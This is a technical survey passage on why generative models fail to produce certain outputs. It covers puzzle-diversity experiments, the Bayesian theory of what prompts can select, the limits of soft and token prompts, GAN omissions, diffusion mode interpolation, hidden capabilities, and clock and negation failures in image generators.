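Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, come closest to separating answers that a model can no longer give from answers that it can give but doesn't. They used puzzles with two to six known solutions. In one set, facts such as "E1 is not in V2" leave several ways to match five items with five values. They first asked six open-weight models for any solution, then added facts that ruled out all but one solution and checked whether the models found it.

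When a puzzle had several solutions, every model gave one of them far more often than chance would predict. On puzzles with six solutions, the three main models gave the rarest one 4% to 10% of the time. When added facts left only one solution, these models found it at least 95% of the time on average, however rarely they had given it before.

Added facts also make a puzzle easier, so this doesn't prove that the models could have found the rare solutions unaided. But Hou and Tang also relabelled the values and shuffled the facts, which adds no information. This raised the effective number of solutions, as a share of all solutions, by 28 to 43 percentage points. Verbalized Sampling scored 23 to 24 points lower than shuffling in the main models. Raising the temperature by 0.25 added only 2 to 7 points, and telling models to choose at random had almost no effect.

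Shuffling works on these puzzles because the favourite solution is often the first one an orderly search would reach, and shuffling changes which solution comes first. It failed on calendar problems, where most models favoured the earliest free time whatever order the prompt listed the meetings in.

The tests included three post-trained checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think, from the same series as in the Olmo 3 study. The checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning already favoured one solution, and adding facts still led it to produce the others. But Hou and Tang couldn't test base models, so their results don't show whether post-training caused the preference. Results from puzzles with at most six solutions are also weak evidence about stories.

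The deciding experiment would extend this method to Olmo 3's base model and every later checkpoint, using both puzzles and stories. For the stories, researchers could collect many good examples from the base model and group them by premise. They would then measure how often each checkpoint produces each premise with a plain request at its best temperature, with a list or Verbalized Sampling prompt, and with Gacha Decoding. Every method would get the same number of outputs, and only good stories would count. The base model would need worked examples in its prompt, since it isn't trained to follow instructions.

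If the later checkpoints produced nearly all the base model's premises under the better prompts, post-training would have made those premises hard to elicit but not removed them. If some premises were still missing, the researchers could add a hint, such as a setting or a first line. If the base model could produce a missing premise from the hint and the later checkpoint couldn't, that would be good evidence that post-training had removed the ability to come up with it. The hint would have to narrow the choice without giving away the premise, because a model can write up an idea it would never have produced itself.

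## What a prompt can change in theory

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only bring out what those weights can compute from some context. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian statistics to work out what that includes, treating a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. On this account, a prompt is good at making a model do one particular thing but often can't make it produce a chosen mixture of different things.

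### A prompt as evidence

A *task* here is a source of text with its own probabilities, such as angry film reviews or Python programs. Training repeatedly picks a task at random, takes a sequence from it and adjusts the weights to predict each next token better. Nothing in the data has to say which task it was. The best possible predictor under these conditions averages over all the tasks:

ξ(x | c) = Σ P(x | c, τ) · P(τ | c), summed over tasks τ

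Here x is the next token, c is everything before it (including the prompt), and τ is a task. P(x | c, τ) is the probability of x if the task is known to be τ, P(τ | c) is the probability that the task is τ given the context, and ξ is the resulting prediction. If the tasks form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum. Bayes' rule gives the weights in this average:

P(τ | c) ∝ P(c | τ) · P(τ)

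P(τ), the *prior*, is how often training used task τ, and P(c | τ) is how probable the context would be under that task.

A network's expected loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by the forward KL divergence D(ξ ‖ π), where π is the network's distribution. This divergence is zero only if π and ξ make the same predictions. A network that is flexible enough and fully trained therefore behaves like ξ, even though its weights contain no explicit list of tasks.

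A prompt changes c, which shifts probability from some tasks to others. Genewein and colleagues show that for any single task covered in training, some long enough sequence of ordinary tokens will make the ideal predictor nearly optimal. For example, suppose a model trains on coins whose *bias*, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After k heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). To make the model imitate a coin with a bias of 0.8, a user could give it 8 heads in 10 flips, which raises the predicted probability of heads to 75%, or 80 heads in 100 flips, which raises it to 79.4%.

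### Two limits

A prompt can't supply a substantially new task. If P(τ) is zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the context. Suppose a user wants the coin model to alternate heads and tails. Every coin in its training had independent flips, so after a thousand perfectly alternating flips the ideal predictor still gives heads a probability of 50%. A bias that never came up in training wouldn't count as substantially new, because coins with nearly the same bias did. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that substantially new tasks are much harder to identify for large language models, because nobody knows the full range of tasks in the pretraining data and the models can carry out sophisticated procedures within a context.

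A prompt also often can't keep several tasks probable at once, because evidence tends to concentrate the probability on one of them. In the coin model, the variance of the remaining distribution over biases is at most 1/(4n) after n flips, so after 100 flips its standard deviation is at most 0.05, whatever the results. The distribution also has a single peak for any number of flips, so no sequence of flips can make two separate biases likely and the biases between them unlikely.

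### The two-coin example

Suppose the model has to imitate someone who picks one of two coins with equal probability and then keeps flipping it. One coin lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. A prompt of three heads and three tails matches the overall frequencies, but it is equally likely under either coin, so it gives the model no evidence about which one was picked.

If the first new flip is heads, the 0.8 coin is four times as likely to have produced it as the 0.2 coin. The probability that this is the 0.8 coin rises to 80%, and the probability of another head is 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68. The prompted model now has four heads in seven flips, so it predicts heads with probability 5/9, or about 0.56.

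| New flips so far | Correct for the mixture | Model with no prompt | Model with balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One head | 68% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Eight heads, two tails | 80% | 75% | 66.7% |

The balanced prompt does worse than no prompt because it is evidence for a coin with a bias near 0.5, and neither coin has such a bias. The same prompt would help if the coins had biases of 0.4 and 0.6, since the correct prediction after one head would then be 52%. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Why Is Prompting Hard?* that a prompt can only partly improve a model's imitation of two coins when their biases are far apart.

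### Why this matters for variety

A request for variety is often a request for such a mixture. A parent who wants bedtime stories that are sometimes funny and sometimes frightening probably wants each story to be clearly one or the other. A model that repeated the coin model's error would make every story slightly funny and slightly frightening. The average over many stories might still look right, just as the prompted coin model produces the right overall share of heads.

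The limit applies to a single fixed prompt. A program could flip a fair coin and, depending on the result, give the model a prompt with mostly heads or one with mostly tails. Each prompt then has to select only one task, which prompts do well. Wenliang and colleagues mention combining several prompted predictors like this, and Gacha Decoding does something similar for stories. Verbalized Sampling avoids the limit by putting several answers into one output.

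Whether the limit applies depends on the prior. If training had used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave both equally probable. An unusual prompt can also widen the range of tasks. Suppose 99% of training sequences came from a fair coin and 1% from a coin that always lands tails. Each tail in the prompt doubles the odds of the second coin. After seven tails its probability is about 56%, so the two coins are almost equally likely, but after 15 it is 99.7%. Genewein and colleagues show that typical prompts narrow the range on average, and that only an atypical prompt can widen it.

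Text may well be more like these exceptions than like the evenly spread coins. Comedies and horror stories could form separate clusters, in which case the theory allows a prompt that leaves the model able to produce either. Unlike the coin model, which can only take flips as input, a language model can also take a description of the mixture. Genewein and colleagues construct a predictor that treats its prompt as a program specifying the desired mixture, though they call the construction artificial. In practice a description may not be enough, as Hou and Tang found when they told models to choose at random.

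### Tuned prompts and changed weights

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on two small networks trained on coins of every bias. One was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a single attention layer. The other was an LSTM, an older design. They compared three main ways of adapting each network:

- *Token prompts*: they tried all 64 sequences of six flips and kept the best.
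- *Soft prompts*: they replaced the six tokens with six vectors and tuned the numbers in them by gradient descent. These vectors needn't correspond to any token, so a user couldn't type them.
- *Weight changes*: they retrained all the weights or only some of them. One version, LoRA, adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights.

The table gives the results for the transformer.

| Method | Target: one coin, bias 0.2 | Target: equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 |
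|---|---|---|
| Best six-token prompt | Not optimal | Not optimal |
| Six-vector soft prompt | Optimal | Better than no prompt, but not optimal |
| Retraining all weights, or LoRA | Optimal or close to it | Optimal |

The token prompts failed on the single coin because they were too short. One head in six flips gives a prediction of 25%, and no heads gives 12.5%, so none of the 64 prompts gives 20%. A longer prompt would come close.

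A soft prompt of 25 vectors also failed to reach the optimum on the mixture, so prompt length doesn't explain the failure. The Bayesian theory doesn't cover soft prompts, because the tuned vectors can put a network into internal states that no sequence of flips would produce. The experiment is therefore evidence that the limit extends beyond the cases where the theory requires it, but not proof, since a different tuning method might have done better.

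One result is hard to explain with the Bayesian account. A soft prompt made a transformer with random, untrained weights imitate the two-coin mixture fairly well. The transformer's predictions got worse quickly after 50 flips, the sequence length used for tuning, and the same method had little effect on an untrained LSTM. An untrained network has no learned prior for a prompt to shift, so the soft prompt must have worked in some other way.

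### Selecting and combining skills

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reached a similar limit by studying attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average over the positions it can use. If a one-vector prefix is added in front of the text, the head's output in that layer becomes

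new output = a · v + (1 − a) · old output

where a is the share of attention that goes to the prefix and v is a fixed vector that depends on the prefix. Everything else shrinks by the same factor. If one word had 60% of the attention and another had 20%, a prefix that takes half leaves them with 30% and 10%, still a ratio of three to one. Retraining the weights can change that ratio.

The team tested this with *prefix-tuning*, which inserts tuned vectors at every layer and can do anything a soft prompt or typed prompt can. They trained a one-layer transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, and it reached 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while tuning a one-vector prefix for the same task gave 0%.

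They then trained a model on equal proportions of four tasks, which were sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each, and adding two to each. Without a prefix, the model performed each task about a quarter of the time because nothing in the input indicated which one was wanted. With a tuned prefix, it performed the chosen task with 90% to 98% accuracy. This closely matches the Bayesian account, in which the prefix selects one of several tasks the model has learned.

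Prefixes could also combine skills. With a ten-vector prefix, a larger model trained on the same four tasks learned to sort numbers and then add one with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% when asked to replace each number with its count in the list, so that 3, 5, 3 becomes 2, 1, 2. That task needs matching and counting, which the model had not learned from the other four.

The attention-based explanation is weaker for deep models. Petrov and colleagues note that a prefix in one layer can alter attention in the next. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably and still performed badly, so a fixed attention pattern probably doesn't explain the poor performance. The small models did fail, but it is less clear how many of their failures also occur in large ones.

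*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a given transformer layer that meets certain conditions, one can construct small sets of inputs and outputs that no prompt of any length can make the layer reproduce. This holds for soft prompts, and therefore for typed prompts, which are a special case. The paper also proves that, for some deeper transformers, a prompt can fit only data in which different inputs always have different outputs, so such a model couldn't learn from a prompt to give two questions the same answer.

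### More powerful prompts

Other theorems seem to contradict this. Wang and colleagues also construct a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class when given the right soft prompt. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer can compute anything a computer can, using only token prompts. The prompt encodes a program, and the transformer carries it out step by step, writing down intermediate results.

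These results don't contradict the limits, because they concern different weights. Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer to run programs, and they assume exact arithmetic. Their theorem shows that with some weights, a transformer can compute any computable function if given the right prompt, but it doesn't show that training produces such weights.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove the need for special weights. They prove that a one-layer transformer with random weights can almost surely approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given a suitable soft prompt. Each prompt vector stores an example input xᵢ and its output yᵢ, and attention averages the outputs, giving more weight to examples close to the new input x:

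prediction = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h² )

The bandwidth h sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance.

Reducing the error requires a longer prompt. If the inputs vary in d independent ways and the function doesn't change too abruptly, the error with n vectors shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving the error takes about three times as many vectors when d = 1 and 64 times as many when d = 10. The vectors may also need very large entries, and nobody can type such vectors as text.

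In this construction, the prompt contains the knowledge, and the network only looks it up. A model that succeeds with a powerful enough prompt therefore may not have learned the task in training.

Typed prompts are more restricted. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that no transformer can solve every possible task with token prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. Part of the reason is that long answers outnumber short prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens but V¹⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens, so most of those answers have no 50-token prompt that makes them the likely output. But nearly all of them are gibberish, so we can infer little from this count about sensible answers.

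Yu and colleagues also prove that a short prompt hardly changes the average loss per token on a long enough answer. The theorem compares predictions for a fixed answer, so it does not rule out using a short prompt to vary a long story. When the model generates the story itself, a prompt that changes the opening also changes the text from which the model generates the rest. They also show that if a prompt is long enough relative to the question and answer, the model gives the same answer to different questions of the same length that end in the same token. The required prompt length depends on the model.

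### From coins to language models

A large language model only approximates an ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues list several differences, including limited capacity, limited data, imperfect training and inputs unlike anything in training. They expect the gap to narrow as models improve. But their theory describes models trained only to predict data, so it should fit Olmo 3's base model better than the assistants trained from that model. The theory can still explain why it is easier for a prompt to select one behaviour than a balanced mixture, but it can't predict which stories a particular assistant is unable to write.

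### Missing prompts and undiscovered prompts

When a prompt fails, a better one may exist that nobody has tried. A proof like Wang and colleagues' rules out every prompt for the model it covers. An exhaustive search rules out only prompts up to the length searched, and for a language model it is impractical even at short lengths. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10³⁰ prompts of six tokens. Tuning a soft prompt covers more possibilities than trying a few typed prompts, but gradient descent can also miss a prompt that works.

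Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a good enough token prompt of limited length exists, even for one question with one required answer. This means checking a proposed prompt is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses transformers built to encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't show that the search is this hard for any model in use.

Good prompts can also look wrong. Wenliang and colleagues looked for the best prompt to make a model trained on two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.7, imitate the 0.7 coin. The best prompt is all heads, even though a sequence with 70% heads would look more like that coin's output. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.7 coin by 3.5, while each tail multiplies them by 0.375. Five heads therefore give odds of about 525 to 1, compared with 56 to 1 for four heads and a tail. Someone who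 didn't know which coins the model had trained on would have little reason to try five heads.

In another experiment, the model repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. It won less with prompts that showed an expert playing than with the best prompts, which showed little exploration and mostly plays on the better machine.

The team also tested language models on film reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote many candidate prompts meant to bring out positive or negative reviews, and the researchers measured how well each one helped GPT-2 and Gemma 3 predict real reviews. The best prompt's own sentiment didn't always match that of the reviews. The researchers seldom identified the best candidate with 250 test reviews, and needed about 1,700 to identify it half the time. In the coin experiments, many other prompts did almost as well as the best one, so missing the best may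 make little difference. The greater risk is that a user tries only prompts that resemble the desired output, when the ones that work look quite different.

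## What image generators show about missing and malformed content

A failed prompt looks much the same whether the model can't do what the user wants or the user hasn't found the right words. The difference is easier to investigate in pictures, because anyone can count the people in a scene or the fingers on a hand. An image generator may never have learned to draw people. It may blend real hands into one with six fingers. Or it may be able to draw a woman in a hat but fail to when asked. Researchers have found all three failures in older or very small models, and their results help explain why many current generators still draw clocks at 10:10 whatever time the user requests.

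### Objects that a generator leaves out

Before diffusion models, the leading image generators were *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which train two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. The generator learns only from the discriminator's response to the pictures it makes. The discriminator may accept a realistic street with nobody in it, so the generator may never learn to draw people. Unlike a text model's pretraining, GAN training doesn't push the generator to cover all of its data.

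Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, worked out which objects GANs had dropped. Another network labelled every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real pictures as one of 336 kinds of object, such as a bed or a curtain, and the team compared the totals. A GAN trained on photographs of churches gave too few pixels to people, cars and fences. (Image recall might show that something was missing, but not what.) The team also combined the differences into one number:

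FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr( Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½ )

Here μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts for each kind of object in generated and real pictures, and Σ_g and Σ_t describe how those counts vary together. On bedrooms, a GAN called WGAN-GP scored 428, Progressive GAN 85 and StyleGAN 23. Two random samples of real bedrooms scored about 6 against each other. StyleGAN therefore came fairly close to the real mix of objects, but its images still had too few doors, wardrobes and people.

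Low counts show that a GAN seldom draws something, not that it can't. To test its ability, the team tried to make Progressive GAN reproduce particular photographs. Searching for the right random numbers failed because the network had too many layers. The team therefore kept only the later layers, G_f, and searched for an internal state r that would reproduce the photograph:

r* = the r that minimises the distance between G_f(r) and the photograph

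The later layers can produce every picture that the whole generator can, so if they can't produce a picture, neither can the whole generator. The method reproduced the GAN's own pictures almost perfectly, which suggests that its failures on photographs weren't just failures of the search. Those failures don't quite prove that the later layers can't produce the photographs, because the search stayed close to states that the earlier layers would produce.

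In the reconstructions, the missing objects, including large human figures, disappeared completely rather than becoming blurred or distorted. Given a photograph of a dining room, the bedroom GAN turned a table with a white cloth into something like a bed. Rarity doesn't explain the omissions, since the church GAN dropped people but kept some objects that were less common in its training photographs. These GANs had no text encoder and the photographs did contain people, so the fault was in the generator and how it was trained. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) later tested a GAN that also received a class label and found that it reconstructed training photographs better than a standard GAN did. Changing the training can therefore recover some of the missing content.

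### Extra fingers and repeated shapes

Diffusion models can produce outputs that fall between two kinds of training example, where there are no training data. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, named this *mode interpolation* and showed it first with numbers instead of pictures. They trained a small model on 50,000 numbers in clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. None of the training numbers was near 1.5, which is ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster center. Yet when the model generated 100 million numbers, some fell in the gaps between clusters. These in-between numbers became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps or a wider gap.

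The cause is how the model removes noise. At each step, it estimates the clean value behind a noisy one. Suppose the only real values are 1 and 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. For a noisy value of 1.45, the best estimate is 1.01, while for 1.55 it is 1.99. A neural network tends to learn a smooth curve instead of this sudden jump, so it may estimate 1.4 for a value near the middle, and the output ends up between the two real values.

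The same smoothing appears in the *score*, the slope of the log-probability, which sets the direction the sampler moves. Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's score with the exact one without changing the sampling process. Numbers no longer appeared in the gaps, so the fault was in what the network had learned.

Their next experiment used small black-and-white pictures with three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training picture had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated ones did. Averaging two pictures pixel by pixel would give two faint squares, not two solid ones, so any blending must happen in the network's internal representation. A two-dimensional map of that representation placed pictures with two squares between those with one square near the top and those with one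 near the bottom. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with numbers, because such maps can distort distances.

The team also trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, and it still drew hands with missing or extra fingers. So hidden fingers in training photographs, a common explanation for bad hands, can't be the whole cause. Mode interpolation is a plausible alternative, but the team couldn't repeat its decisive test because nobody knows the exact score for hands.

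Malformed outputs also leave a trace while the model is producing them. The model's estimate of the finished output, x̂₀, usually settles down for a valid sample but keeps changing for a malformed one. The proposed detection signal is the variance of that estimate over a chosen range of steps:

Hal(x) = average over steps t of ( x̂₀(t) − mean of x̂₀ )²

| Data | Malformed outputs removed | Valid outputs kept |
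|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points in a grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

When malformed outputs are rare, the filter is less useful than these figures suggest. Among 1,000 pictures of shapes, about 50 would be malformed, and the filter would remove 48 of them along with 48 valid ones. The result for hands comes from only about 130 labelled pictures.

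Malformed outputs can also reduce variety if developers train new models on them. When Aithal and colleagues trained each new model on the previous model's outputs, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one by the twentieth generation. Filtering out high-variance samples slowed the loss of variety.

Later work supports smoothing as the cause. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) made the learned score smoother by penalising large weights more heavily and by using less training data. Both changes put more numbers in the gaps. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes sharpening the score in the gaps.

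Removing all the smoothing would probably be a mistake, though. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, argues that smoothing also lets diffusion models produce new examples instead of copies of their training data. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that not every interpolation is a hallucination. A face lit from an angle between two in the training photographs is useful variety, but interpolating between two real hand poses may produce a hand with six fingers.

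### An ability that ordinary prompts miss

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models to draw coloured circles. They described the task as a *concept space*, a map with colour on one axis and size on the other. The training pictures covered three corners of the map: large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for the fourth, small blue circles, which the model had never seen. They used classifiers to identify the colour and size of each output, which let them trace the model's path across the map during training.

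The speed of learning depended on the *concept signal*, which measures how much a picture changes when one concept changes:

σᵢ = | ∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ |

Here z lists the concepts, such as colour and size, and G is the process that turns them into a picture. Increasing the contrast between red and blue made the model learn colour sooner. When size had the stronger signal, a model asked for small blue circles first drew small red ones. Later in training, its outputs turned sharply towards the correct colour.

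The team suspected that the model could already draw small blue circles at that turn, before ordinary requests produced them. To check, they tried two interventions on copies of the model saved throughout training. *Overprompting* exaggerated the requested colour, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The other added or subtracted a component for a concept, such as blue, inside the network.

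Both interventions worked consistently in all five training runs from about 6,000 steps. Neither worked much before the turn, so they weren't simply painting any circle blue. Ordinary requests reached nearly 100% accuracy only after about 8,000 steps in some runs, and never did in others. When the team put the request-processing component from the end of training into earlier copies of the model, ordinary requests worked from about the same point as the interventions. So the generator had learned to draw small blue circles before the model learned to connect the request to that ability.

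A model trained on photographs of celebrities showed a similar gap. Its training data included no women in hats, and ordinary requests for them still failed after two million training steps. But changing the model's internal state produced them starting at about 500,000 steps.

Incomplete captions can cause the problem too. Park and colleagues hid the word "red" in some captions for red triangles. The more often they hid it, the more the model's "blue" triangles shifted through purple to red, because "triangle" had come to imply red. When they hid it half the time, overprompting produced blue triangles after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps. People rarely write that a strawberry is red, and Park and colleagues compare their result to a modern generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

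### The full wine glass

Image generators have the same difficulty with wine glasses. People usually leave space above the wine, and captions rarely mention the space, so models come to associate "a glass of wine" with a partly filled glass. OpenAI's older DALL-E models were notorious for failing to draw a glass filled to the brim.

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's earlier image generators with one built into its language model GPT-4o. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the new generator. Windows Central then reported that a Reddit user had produced an image of a glass filled to the brim, and a participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Can’t ChatGPT* suggested closing the topic as resolved. These are individual successes, so they don't show how often the generator fails.

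The training images are the most likely cause, and the proposed fixes involve more training. Rapidata trained an older generator further, using feedback on its pictures, in *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) documents similar failures with other containers and uses synthetic training images to address them. GPT-4o's success doesn't help locate the fault, because OpenAI changed the generator, its training and its text processing all at once.

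Wording still matters with newer models. According to *Follow Up*, a post by a user of Google's Nano Banana 2, a request for "a full glass of wine" produced a glass that most restaurants would call full. That output is valid because most people who order a full glass don't want it to spill.

Other odd requests have also become easier. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) lists 11 pictures that ChatGPT couldn't get right in three tries in November 2024, and reports that it did much better by July 2025. But unusual pictures remain harder than ordinary ones. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), most open models scored well on pictures that follow the facts but much worse on ones that contradict them, even when the prompt stated exactly what to draw. Closed models did better.

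### Clocks stuck at 10:10

Clocks allow a more precise test because their hands are either in the right place or not. Watch advertisements nearly always show 10:10. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 generators for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time. In 67% of the pictures, all three clocks showed 10:10.

The study then tested 20 current models on drawing clocks that showed 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave the times in digits, all three clocks were right in 34% of pictures. Describing where each hand should point was no more successful, at 30%. Also attaching a simple drawing of the dials raised the share to 75%. For some of the models, the table shows how many of nine pictures had all three clocks right.

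| Model | Time in digits | Hands described in words | Words and a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.3 Image | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Krea 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Current models therefore range from complete success to complete failure. AI models read the clocks, and the two main readers agreed on 96% of the dials, but nobody has checked a sample of the readings they agreed on by eye. The scoring also allowed the minute hand to be five minutes off. Under a stricter rule, the share of correct pictures fell to 19% with digits and 69% with the drawing.

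The advertising photographs probably explain why 10:10 is the default, although Cazzaniga didn't test this. They don't explain why a written time so often fails to change it. In a pilot test, Seedream 4 printed 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in the clocks' date windows but left every hand at 10:10, so the text encoder clearly hadn't caused the failure by losing the digits. MAI Image 2.5 could also draw the hands in other positions, since it got every picture right when given the drawing. These models seem to fail at converting a written time into the angles of the hands. However, the drawing contains the answer, so copying it doesn't show that a model can work out the angles itself.

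Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, supplied that step directly. In four older models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, fewer than 1% of clocks had both hands within 6° of the requested time. The team converted each time into two angles, measured clockwise from 12:

hour hand = 360° · (h + m/60) / 12,  minute hand = 360° · m / 60

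At 2:35, the hour hand is at 77.5° and the minute hand is at 210°. The team added a small network that turned these angles into special tokens in the prompt, and trained it along with a set of adapters in Stable Diffusion 2.1's generator. After training, between 63% and 78% of clocks were correct, depending on the automatic reader used.

The text encoder's weights stayed frozen, so it didn't need retraining. But the new training pictures showed times from the whole 12-hour cycle, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the effect of the angle tokens. The failure in these older models could come from the training images, the link between text and generator, or both.

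### Objects the user asks to leave out

Asking a generator to leave something out often has the opposite effect. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven versions of open models on pairs of requests such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". On average, the models satisfied 85% of the requests for a colour but only 31% of the requests to avoid one. Most cups aren't red, so a model that ignored the colour word should do much better than 31%. Naming the colour probably makes the models more likely to include it. To confirm this, the benchmark would need a third prompt that mentions no colour.

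Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, included closed models. They measured

sensitivity = presence when requested − presence when forbidden

where a perfect model would score 1. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because people counted 6.2% of a sample of open-model results as clear successes while the automatic measure counted only 0.5%. But people also still saw the forbidden content in 87% of the pictures that were supposed to leave it out. The models almost never drew something only when told not to, so they weren't reading the instruction backwards.

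Neither study tested GPT 2.5 Flare, which drew every clock correctly, so the newest closed models may do better.

Researchers disagree about why image generators draw objects that the prompt says to leave out. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, partly blame the training data, which contain almost no explicit negations. This is plausible because captions describe what a picture shows and rarely mention what is absent. *SpaceVLM* (2025) gives evidence that the text encoder is at fault. Its method removes the unwanted concept from the encoder's output, which improved accuracy by up to 37% without changing the generator, a GAN called GALIP. The GAN could leave the object out once the text embedding no longer contained it.

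A better encoder may not be enough for other generators. When Elfatairy and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an encoder trained to handle negation, its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two versions also used different guidance strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Stable Diffusion also differs from GALIP in architecture, since it receives an embedding for each token rather than one for the whole prompt. *ORCA* (2026) argues that for complex prompts in general, the encoder preserves the necessary information but training doesn't teach the generator to use it.

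Whatever the cause, these generators can draw a desk without a lamp, and they sometimes do when the prompt mentions only a desk. The simplest remedy is to ask for a desk and not mention lamps. Many programs also have a separate field, called a negative prompt, that steers the picture away from whatever the user types there. The user can type "lamp" in that field instead of relying on the model to interpret the word "without".

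## What a failed correction by prompt shows about training

Someone asks a chatbot to stop using the word "tapestry", rephrases the request four times, and still gets tapestries. It is natural to conclude that the model learned something wrong, since the user changed everything except the weights and nothing helped. The full argument has five steps:

1. Several reasonable prompts failed to correct the output.
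2. If the weights could readily produce the right output, one of those prompts would probably have brought it out.
3. So the weights probably can't produce it, or they favour something else too strongly.
4. Training set the weights.
5. So training probably rewarded the wrong thing or failed to teach the right one.

The argument is strongest when the prompts are clear and varied, the model follows similar requests, and the fault appears in every deployment of the same weights. If the chatbot stops using "kaleidoscope" when asked but can't stop using "tapestry", it understands this kind of request. The problem must then be specific to "tapestry", and it is most likely in the weights.

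Step 2 is the weak one. If the serving software drops the right token after the model has computed it, no change to the prompt will help. A system prompt may require what the user is trying to prevent, as when an app limits answers to 100 words and the user keeps asking for more detail. The user's own prompt may also be unsuitable. For example, image generators often add a lamp when someone asks for a desk without one. The model may also have an ability that ordinary prompts don't elicit. One diffusion model could draw small blue circles before anyone could get them by asking. The user may also want something that no single prompt can select, such as an even mixture of two very different kinds of story. Even an ideal predictor can fail at that, so the failure doesn't show that training went wrong.

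### How much a failed prompt counts

An example with invented numbers shows how these rivals affect the conclusion. Suppose a strange output has three possible causes, all equally likely at first: a serving fault, a learned habit, or a bad context, such as an earlier joke that the model keeps returning to. A corrective prompt fails with probability 0.95 if the cause is a serving fault, 0.6 if it is a learned habit, and 0.1 if it is a bad context. Since the causes start out equal, Bayes' rule gives

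P(learned habit | failure) = 0.6 / (0.95 + 0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.36

The same calculation gives about 0.58 for a serving fault and 0.06 for a bad context. The failed prompt has mainly made a bad context unlikely, and has barely changed the probability of a learned habit, which was 0.33 before the test.

More failed prompts don't necessarily strengthen the case for a training problem. If three prompts fail, and each had the same independent chance of failing, the probabilities become 0.80 for a serving fault, 0.20 for a learned habit and 0.001 for a bad context. Repeatedly rewording the prompt can therefore produce stronger evidence of a serving fault than of a training problem. But real prompts aren't independent. A habit strong enough to survive one request will often survive a paraphrase of it, so three similar failures are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

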